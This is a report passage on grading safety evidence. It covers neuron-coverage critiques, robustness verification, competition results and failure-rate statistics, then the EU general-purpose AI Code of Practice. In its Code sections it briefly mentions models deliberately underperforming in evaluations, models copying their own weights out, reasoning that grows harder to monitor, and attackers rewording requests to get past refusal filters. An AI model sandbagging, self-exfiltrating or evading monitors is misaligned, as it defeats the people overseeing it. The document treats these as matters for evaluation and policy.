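*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes such successes mainly to the search for wrong answers. Coverage criteria divide a space into small regions, and in the paper's preliminary experiments, images that fool a network turned up throughout that space. If errors are everywhere, reaching a new region is not a good way to find them.

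Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) later ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They generated 2,095 test suites with over 200,000 images for eight networks: four that recognised handwritten digits, two that recognised objects and two that steered cars. They used two standard attack algorithms, which make small changes to an image so that the network gets it wrong. They added a term that rewards the algorithm for spreading activity across more neurons, varied the term's strength, and measured how neuron coverage correlated with three qualities of the test suites.

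| Quality of the test suite | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| Natural-looking images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of the network's answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Higher coverage was rarely associated with finding more errors, and more often with finding fewer. The images also tended to look less natural, which matters because safety engineers care more about errors on scenes that can occur.

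The experiment's design may exaggerate the harm. The reward for coverage competes with the attack for the same small changes to the image, so a stronger reward leaves less room for causing an error. The experiment is better evidence against generating tests to increase coverage than against measuring the coverage of existing tests. Harel-Canada and colleagues similarly cautioned that they had found a lack of correlation and were not claiming that neuron coverage was useless.

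*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compares the coverage of selected subsets of tests with the number of faults they reveal, and concludes that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the limited correlation stated in its title.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that Yan and colleagues retrained networks on images from a coverage-guided program and found that quality did not rise with coverage. An ordinary attack algorithm that ignored coverage was more effective.

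There is also reason to expect neuron coverage to perform poorly on the failures that matter most. If the training set contains no kneeling people, the network may have no neurons that respond to them, and a test set without kneeling people can still activate every neuron. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) makes the more general point that high coverage may only mean that the test set shares the training set's biases.

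The figure would be almost as high for an untrained network with random parameters. If each neuron in such a network is active for half of all images, ten unrelated images activate 99.9% of the neurons at least once.

### Refined coverage criteria

Defenders of the approach accept that the original measure is crude. One refinement divides each neuron's normal output range into sections and counts how many of them the tests reach. With 1,000 sections per neuron, a network of 10,000 neurons has 10 million targets, so a few images no longer achieve full coverage. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes another refinement, modelled on MC/DC, that checks whether a change in one neuron's sign independently changes the sign of a neuron in the next layer. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* focuses on the neurons that contribute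 most to the result, and reports that doing so is useful on several systems.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) is the most ambitious defence of coverage criteria. It argues that earlier criteria fail because they reduce continuous outputs to a few states and treat each neuron separately. It proposes a replacement, NLC (neural coverage), which measures how widely the outputs in each layer vary and how they vary together. The paper reports that NLC correlates with a test suite's diversity and its ability to reveal faults.

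Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, found a basic problem with the coverage measure NLC, which can fall when tests are added to a suite. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its outputs. Two tests with outputs of +10 and −10 give a variance of 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

NLC's inventors avoid the fall by ignoring any test that does not raise the value, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. Running the ±10 tests first gives 100, while running the ±5 tests first gives 62.5. In experiments on real networks, Kim and colleagues found that order alone could lower the result by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a table could not set a target of 100%.

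Kim and colleagues also question the favourable results. The original study tested whether NLC ranked test suites in order of diversity, but a more diverse suite does not necessarily have higher coverage. They criticise the design of NLC and of its evaluation, but do not prove that NLC cannot find faults.

Neuron coverage could still easily enter a standard, because it looks familiar and software can calculate it. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that reports six versions, including one based on MC/DC. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (2025), an overview of testing for AI systems, has a clause on specialist coverage measures. An assessor could check in seconds that a team had reached 90% coverage, but nobody knows how much safer 90% is than 60%. On present evidence, neuron coverage should get a dash at every SIL.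 It may help a team spot a very uniform test set, but the team should not get credit for a high score.

### What a robustness proof proves

Formal verification has a much clearer meaning. The usual property, local robustness, concerns one image x₀ that the network classifies correctly, and a distance ε. The team wants to prove that

if |x_j − x₀_j| ≤ ε for every pixel j, then the network gives x the same class as x₀.

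With ε = 2/255, each pixel can become up to two brightness steps lighter or darker. Even a picture of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours has 3,072 values that can each take five levels, so nobody can test every combination, but a proof covers all of them.

The leading tools calculate limits on each neuron's output, layer by layer. Suppose a change d in the input lies between −1 and 1, and the network calculates

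score = 1.5 − max(0, d) − max(0, −d).

A positive score means that the network detects a person. Each "max" term lies between 0 and 1, so a simple calculation gives a lower bound of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which is too low to prove detection. The tool then considers positive and negative d separately. If d is positive, the last term is zero, and if d is negative, the other term is zero. The score is at least 0.5 in both cases, which proves that the network always detects the person.

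The first attempt failed because the simple limits allowed both terms to reach 1 at once, which is impossible. Splitting removes this error but takes time, because 30 undecided neurons can produce up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) cases. Researchers have therefore put much of their work into tighter limits that need fewer splits.

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods. A team defines a model of the network, states the requirement mathematically, and runs a tool that returns a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. The team can check whether the output stays stable within a given limit, or find how large the limit can be. According to the standard, statistics can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance under varying conditions, but proving it requires formal analysis.

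The standard also states the main drawback, which is that a local guarantee applies only to the chosen sample and not to other samples in the dataset. A global property covers all possible inputs, but is hard to state unless each input has a clear meaning of its own. For example, engineers can specify sensible ranges for the speed and distance of another aircraft, but not for an individual pixel in a photograph.

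The draft of ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 (2025) treats formal methods as a complement to testing, and the results of the latest competition support this modest role.

### The 2026 verification competition

A yearly competition compares neural-network verification tools on the same problems. Eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and eleven teams competed on 30 sets in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The networks ranged from under 300 parameters to 138 million.

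The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The rate varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Proved | Counterexample | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, five inputs | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small object detector | 66 | 0 | 6 |
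| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Indoor object recognition with a moving camera | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The figures all come from one tool, α,β-CROWN. Size is evidently not the only obstacle to verification, because the tool proved every property it was given for the largest network but none for traffic-sign networks with fewer than two million parameters. Some of the properties for the largest network allowed only one pixel to change. The traffic-sign networks use simplified arithmetic, with most parameters limited to +1 and −1. One of them recognised 96% of ordinary German signs correctly, so high accuracy gives little assurance of robustness.

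These rates don't predict how often a tool would succeed on a company's own images. For the classifiers with 100 classes, the organisers of that task removed images for which a simple method could find a proof, which made the problems harder. For another set, they removed images for which a standard attack found a counterexample. The time limit was often 100 seconds, whereas a company could let a tool run for a week.

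Finding counterexamples was easier than finding proofs. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, found 1,007 counterexamples with a standard attack search, 85% of the winner's total, but only 544 proofs. A committee could reasonably recommend such a search at lower SILs because it requires few resources and gives developers actual errors to examine.

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. A tool called Act reported proofs for all 200 problems in one image set, while no other tool reported more than 123. Act may be exceptionally good at these problems, or some of its proofs may be wrong. The set was a poor test for wrong proofs because most images with known counterexamples had been removed.

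The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems without a recorded mistake. Two researchers built it in two months with an AI coding tool. Verification software is becoming easier to produce, so independent checks of its output matter more. Ladner and colleagues want every tool eventually to produce a proof that another program can check. A table entry could already require such a proof, or at least agreement between two separately developed tools.

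### Robust networks can still be unsafe

Some networks are easier to verify because their developers trained them for verification. The competition report gives results for classifiers that sort small images into ten classes. Each classifier was trained with one of the best current methods and tested on 10,000 images.

| Distance ε | Network | Correct on ordinary images | Proved correct within ε | Not settled in 1,000 seconds |
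|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

Training for the larger distance cost 26 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images, which would be a bad exchange for a person detector.

The results don't show which of the first two networks is more robust. If all the undecided images turned out to be robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. A team that chose the network with more proofs might be choosing the one that is easier to analyse rather than the more robust one.

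The small distances tested are a more serious limitation. The indoor recognition task, designed with robots in mind, includes camera movements of ten micrometres, which a robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second covers in seven millionths of a second. The tool also considers every image whose pixels stay between the darkest and brightest values seen during the movement, so some of the six counterexamples may be images that no camera position would produce.

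Realistic changes to a picture are usually much larger than two brightness steps, and they have a pattern. If a worker in dark overalls moves one pixel to the left in front of a white wall, the pixels at the edge change by perhaps 200 steps. A proof for two steps does not cover this movement, let alone steam or the artificial haze in the traffic-sign example. Researchers can specify some larger changes directly, such as rotating a picture by up to five degrees, but they cannot specify every posture a person can take.

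A proof also does not cover images that the team did not collect. If the network is proved robust on 66% of test images, that figure is an estimate from a sample, and it applies to the warehouse only if those images resemble what the robot sees there. The proof applies to a mathematical function, while the robot runs a program that rounds its numbers. The competition organisers had to specify the software version and processor type because differences in rounding can change borderline counterexamples.

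The aircraft task comes closer to checking a safety property. Its networks advise pilots how to turn, based on five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. Engineers can state what the advice should be over a range of situations. The tool settled all 186 problems, and the 47 counterexamples it found were useful because each describes a situation in which a network breaks its specification.

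A committee could therefore make the grade depend on the inputs. Formal verification could reasonably be HR from SIL 2 upwards for a small network with a few meaningful inputs, such as one that estimates battery charge from voltage, current and temperature. The team could prove, for instance, that the network never reports a nearly empty battery as full. R is more defensible for a camera network, and the entry should state the distance and the share of images that must pass.

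### Measuring the failure rate instead

A committee could also avoid judging techniques and require a measured result. Suppose a component fails on each demand with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in n demands is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure probability is below p, a team needs this chance to be at most 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

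For p = 0.01, the formula gives 298.1, so the team needs 299 demands without a failure. For small p, the result is close to 3/p, which was used for the rounded figures in earlier examples. The table gives the requirement for safety functions that act less than once a year. The last column applies if the team decides before testing to allow one failure.

| SIL | Limit on p | Demands with no failures | Demands with one failure allowed |
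|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 29 | 46 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 299 | 473 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

Suppose a network monitors a plant for smoke and closes a fuel valve when it detects any. To test it for SIL 2, a crew could release smoke 299 times over a few weeks, in different places and light. Testing for SIL 4 would take eight years at ten releases a day. These figures assume that the camera and valve never fail, so the network's failure limit would have to be somewhat stricter.

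This kind of evidence suits learned components well at the lower levels. The team does not need to explain the network's parameters or know which training method works best. Unlike neuron coverage, the test distinguishes a good network from a useless one. Freezing the parameters also helps, because the network in the plant is then exactly the one that passed.

Teams could test hand-written software the same way, but they can also review its code for rare triggers, such as a counter that overflows after 50 days. The alternatives to testing are much weaker for a smoke detector trained on pictures.

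A network must be considerably better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. One that fails once in 200 demands is twice as good as SIL 2 requires, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 demands without a failure. Even a network that fails once in 1,000 demands has a 26% chance of failing the test. A team that expects a few failures should plan a larger test that allows for them.

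The amount of testing needed also depends on how often the function acts. The warehouse robot meets someone ten times an hour, so demonstrating even SIL 1 would take about three million encounters without a miss. Direct testing becomes practical again only if another device also detects people. If a laser scanner misses fewer than one person in 10,000, the network need only catch 99% of those, but the team would have to test it on the kinds of people the scanner misses.

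For SIL 3 and SIL 4, a committee will usually still have to rely partly on techniques. It would then be relying on them most at the levels where their effectiveness is hardest to measure.

### When failure-free tests mislead

The formula is exact, but its conditions are easy to break.

Successive camera frames are not independent, so a team estimating failure probability should count encounters instead of frames. A camera that takes 20 frames per second produces 29,956 frames in about 25 minutes, but if each encounter lasts ten seconds, those frames show only 150 encounters. If the system misses none of them, the team can claim a failure probability below 2%, not the 0.01% bound it would get by counting frames.

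Even encounters may not be independent. If the same ten employees walked past the robot 15 times each, and misses depend mainly on a person's clothes and build, the team has in effect tested ten cases, and ten successes support only a limit of 26%. A useful table entry would have to define what counts as a separate demand.

**Changed conditions.** The result applies to the mix of situations in the test. ISO/IEC warns that the environment of an AI system can change until its inputs no longer match the training data, and the same can happen to test data. Suppose a network misses one person in 10,000, and the company then installs a machine that produces steam in 2% of encounters. If the network misses half of the people in steam, the same weighting as in the fog example gives an overall failure probability of

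0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0101.

That is about 100 times worse, and it moves the result from the edge of the SIL 4 band into the SIL 1 band, even though nothing in the network has changed. The team needs a list of the conditions that the test covered, and someone in the warehouse has to notice when a condition that is not on it appears.

If developers add the test images that a network missed to its training set and then test it on the same images, the network may have memorised them. A perfect score is then little evidence of how well it will handle new images. Only fresh test data fully solves this problem.

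A milder problem arises when a team tests several finished networks and keeps one that passes. The pass may be luck, as with the repeated test rounds for the warehouse robot. If 20 networks each fail on 1% of demands and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes a 299-demand test is 64%.

This problem is surprisingly cheap to correct if the team fixes the 20 networks before anyone sees the test results. Dividing the permitted 5% risk of a wrong pass by 20 gives 0.25%, and the formula then requires

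ln 0.0025 / ln 0.99 ≈ 596.1,

or 597 demands without a failure. Twenty times as many candidates need only twice as many tests. The correction does not work for networks that the team changes after seeing the results, so an assessor would need a record of every time the developers used the test data.

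## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI as a list of recommended measures

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lists safety measures for the most advanced general-purpose AI models. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, may translate a letter for one user and write software for the next, whereas a smoke detector has a single task and a team can count how often it fails. The chapter comes from outside functional safety and has no SILs or HR grades, but its drafters also had to decide which measures to name and when a company may do something else instead.

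### Legal role and signatories

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models and reduce the risks. Systemic risks are large-scale harms that stem from the capabilities of the most advanced models. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), the Act presumes such capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

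The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. Companies that sign the Code can show that they comply with the Act by following it, while others have to find their own way to show compliance. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission promised signatories that enforcement would focus on whether they follow the Code. This protection is incomplete, because the chapter states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

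Kroet (2025) put the number of first signatories at about 26. The Commission's page lists 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI also signed, but only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta is not on the list. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no model with systemic risk, so the Safety and Security chapter would not apply to them.

### Ten commitments and four degrees of firmness

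The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains ten commitments and 32 measures, with details in four appendices. A signatory first writes a framework describing how it manages systemic risks. Before releasing a model, it identifies and analyses the risks and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds mitigations and repeats the process. It then sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable, so it resembles an assurance argument.

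The measures are not equally binding.

| Status of the measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Required | Evaluation by independent outsiders, with two exceptions |
| Required unless an alternative achieves the same objective | Keeping a register of every copy of the model's parameters |
| Sufficient, but not required | Making a board committee responsible for overseeing risk |
| Example only | Filtering the training data |

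This is a kind of grading, but by subject rather than risk. The most specific requirements concern the computers and staff around the model. For the model's own behaviour, signatories must implement "appropriate" safety mitigations that withstand attack, and the eight listed techniques are only examples. It was probably right to prescribe less there, since companies have decades of experience with encryption and very little with training a model to refuse dangerous requests.

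### Requirements for model evaluations

A signatory must evaluate its model for every systemic risk it identifies. These always include large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The chapter gives examples of tests, such as benchmarks, red-teaming (in which testers attack the model) and studies of how much the model helps people with a task, but does not require any particular one. The tests a signatory chooses must be "at least state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. The requirement therefore becomes stricter as the field improves, without a revision to the code, but an assessor has to work out what was state of the art when the signatory ran its tests.

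Appendix 3 is more specific about how to run an evaluation.

- **Rigour.** The results must be sound and reproducible, and must indicate how the model behaves outside the test.
- **Elicitation.** Testers must try to bring out everything the model can do, for example by giving it tools or more computing time. They have to match at least the skill of the attackers in the company's risk scenarios, and reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms.
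- **Safeguards.** The team must test whether its mitigations work, including against people trying to get round them.
- **Resources.** Evaluators need suitable expertise, access and time. The appendix calls 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods.
- **Outside evaluators.** Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified.

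An assessor can check the 20 days in a calendar, but it is much harder to judge whether the testers drew out the model's full capabilities, and two honest teams can report very different results. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success because the model might have been able to do the task.

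Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails at 30 and refuses 30. It scores 70% under OpenAI's cautious rule, which counts refusals as successes, 57% if the team leaves refusals out, and 40% if they count as failures. If extra security measures apply from 50%, the choice of rule can determine whether the company needs them. Testing a version of the model with few safeguards would avoid much of this problem, and Appendix 3 provides for access to such a version where appropriate.

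The Model Report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These let the AI Office see what a test looked like, but they are a weak check for errors. If a software fault spoiled 10% of the runs, there would be a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of the five samples came from a spoiled run. The AI Office would need 29 samples to have a 95% chance of including at least one. It can ask for more than five, although the chapter doesn't specify how many.

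### The security list and its rule on alternatives

The security measures are mainly meant to prevent theft of a model's parameters. The signatory first sets a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers the signatory intends to withstand. These must include non-state attackers, whom the glossary describes as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. They must also include insiders, among them AI models that try to copy themselves to outside systems.

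Appendix 4 then lists 25 objectives, each with a measure for achieving it.

| Objective, shortened | Listed measure, shortened |
|---|---|
| Account for all copies of the parameters | Keep a secure register of devices and locations |
| Prevent access in transit and in storage | Encrypt with at least 256-bit security |
| Prevent unnecessary access through software | Authorise each person and program, and check at least every six months |
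| Reduce the risk that a model copies itself out | Run models in isolated environments |
| Find gaps in access controls | Carry out frequent red-teaming "as appropriate" |

A signatory that deviates from a listed measure must implement "alternative security mitigations that achieve the respective mitigation objectives" and justify them in its Model Report.

Under IEC 61508, developers who leave out an HR technique must give their reasons and agree them with the assessor. The Code is stricter in one respect, because it requires a replacement as well as a reason. It also states the objective beside each measure, so a reviewer knows what the replacement has to achieve. The railway and IEC 61508 tables would be easier to apply if each row also stated its objective.

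The Code is weaker in another respect. Under IEC 61508, the assessor has to agree to a deviation during safety planning, before the team has done most of the work. Under the Code, a company doesn't need the AI Office's agreement before it releases a model. It has to send the Office the Model Report by the release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases. Five of the 25 measures also contain the words "as appropriate", so a company could do little red-teaming and argue that it had not deviated at all.

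If a hired team of ten with €1 million fails to steal the parameters, that one result shows only, at 95% confidence, that such attacks succeed less than 95% of the time. Lowering that limit to 10% would take 29 independent failed attacks and up to €29 million. Reviewers who can inspect the network from inside will usually learn more for the money, which is a good reason to list security measures instead of relying on a measured failure rate.

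The whole security commitment stops applying if anyone can download a more capable model. This makes sense, since a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker one, but it also means that someone else's release can end a company's duties. The chapter leaves unclear whether the commitment still applies when the downloadable model is better at programming but worse at biology.

### Who sets the risk tiers

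A signatory's duties increase with risk, but the signatory largely decides how. For each of the four mandatory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. Its framework outlines the mitigations each tier requires. This is similar to letting a developer write the column headings and fill in the cells of a graded technique table.

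The company must justify its tiers and add a safety margin for errors in its evaluations and for mitigations that may fail. But two companies can still define their tiers differently. For example, one might start its top cyber tier when a model can break into a small company's network, while another might start it only when a model can disrupt a power grid. *Global AI Governance Overview* criticises the Code for giving too little practical guidance on turning such requirements into a working system.

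A capability tier also differs from a SIL, which limits how often a protective function may fail. The tier describes how dangerous the model could be, which is only one of the inputs for deriving a SIL. Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but "moderate" is an acceptable estimate, and the chapter doesn't convert it into a permitted failure rate.

The thresholds that companies don't set themselves are more binary than graded. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has the capabilities that bring it under the systemic-risk rules. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has recommended something closer to a graded scheme, in which only some models would undergo the costlier safety evaluations, with capability as one of the triggers. It also found that safety benchmarks were still in development, so the scheme would need better tests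 than were available.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), these include access to models, orders to reduce risks, and fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk.

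The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described criticism of the pace and resources of enforcement.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well signatories apply each measure, because the AI Office gets the full reports and the public gets summaries only where these are needed to manage the risks. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI has published an account of how its practices line up with the Code, but this is the company's description of its own work. OpenAI also disclosed that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Martino Lena notes that the company released the model anyway and treated its alignment (its tendency to act as people intend) as the main safeguard.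 The chapter sets no minimum for how well people must be able to monitor a model, so this disclosure alone does not establish a breach.

The AI Office has been clarifying the text, and in July 2026 it discussed "marginal-risk" clauses with signatories. These clauses let a company justify going further because a competitor has already deployed a potentially unsafe system. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* records the AI Office's position that they are for exceptional circumstances and need safeguards. In functional safety, by contrast, a chemical plant's SIL does not fall when a neighbouring plant is dangerous.

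The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, covers the measures for allocating responsibility within a company and includes a detailed checklist for one of them. The checklist should help inspectors as long as companies don't mistake completing it for good risk management.

Regulators may grade evaluators before they grade measures. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a planned system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. IEC 61508 similarly grades its requirements for the independence of assessors. The Commission's *Call for participants* announces a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a company for an extended period. One question for the workshop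 is whether public qualification tiers would be useful.

The United States is relying on voluntary commitments to audits and internal controls, as Duball describes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies have set dates in January 2027 for control standards and board reviews.

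### Is a list useful when the methods keep changing?

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects companies to test and secure advanced models. That clarity helps an office with 36 evaluators, who can ask every company for its register of parameter copies and its last six-monthly access review, and compare them across companies.

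Evaluation methods are less suited to a fixed list. The 2025 text does not mention embedded evaluations, and 16 months later the AI Office was asking experts how to conduct them. If the drafters had graded particular benchmarks in 2025, companies might have kept running them to satisfy the table after better tests appeared. The "state-of-the-art" wording avoids this problem but makes the requirement harder to check.

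Martino Lena proposes a compromise in which the AI Office would maintain a public list of the judgement calls companies have to make, and companies would disclose what they decided and why. One obvious entry would be how to count refusals. If every company reported how many tasks its model completed, failed and refused, anyone could calculate all three scores, whichever rule the company preferred. The list would also need fewer revisions than a list of tests.

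There is also little evidence on which to base grades. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) observes that safety benchmarks differ in format and scoring, and often cover only a small part of real use. Its dashboard gives letter grades under the Code's four risks, but these describe test results, not the effect of any measure. The Code could help supply the missing evidence, because signatories have to test their own safeguards and report the limitations. If the AI Office compared the reports, it might learn which safeguards are easiest to circumvent. IEC 61508 has never required anything comparable for its techniques.

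### Could a general-purpose model have an integrity level?

An integrity level belongs to a safety function, and a general-purpose model has no single safety function. A company could try to define one, such as refusing to help with a biological attack, but nobody can estimate the relevant numbers well enough to choose its level. Suppose a group capable of carrying out such an attack asks the model for help once in ten years, and society accepts one successful attack in 10,000 years. The refusal may then fail once in 1,000 demands, which is the limit for SIL 3. If such a group asks only once a century, SIL 2 is enough. If it asks once in ten years but society accepts only one successful attack in a million years, the refusal must meet the strictest end of SIL 4.

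A failure probability also stops being meaningful when the demands come from an opponent. A filter that misses one harmful request in 200 is in the SIL 2 band, yet someone who rewords a request 300 times has a 78% chance of getting through at least once, even if the attempts are independent. Real attackers do better because they learn from each refusal. Once they find a wording that works, others can copy it, and the failure rate for that wording may be close to 100%.

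Some systems built with such a model can still have integrity levels. If a company uses the model for a fixed task in a machine, the task can have a SIL, and the model can be treated like any other learned component, though it is unusually difficult to assess. A mechanism around the model can also have a level, such as a switch that cuts the model's network connection when a monitor raises an alarm. If the switch has to act less than once a year, a team could support SIL 2 for it with 299 failure-free trials, as for the smoke detector. The team could not claim the same for the monitor, because it has to detect dangerous behaviour that nobody has fully specified.
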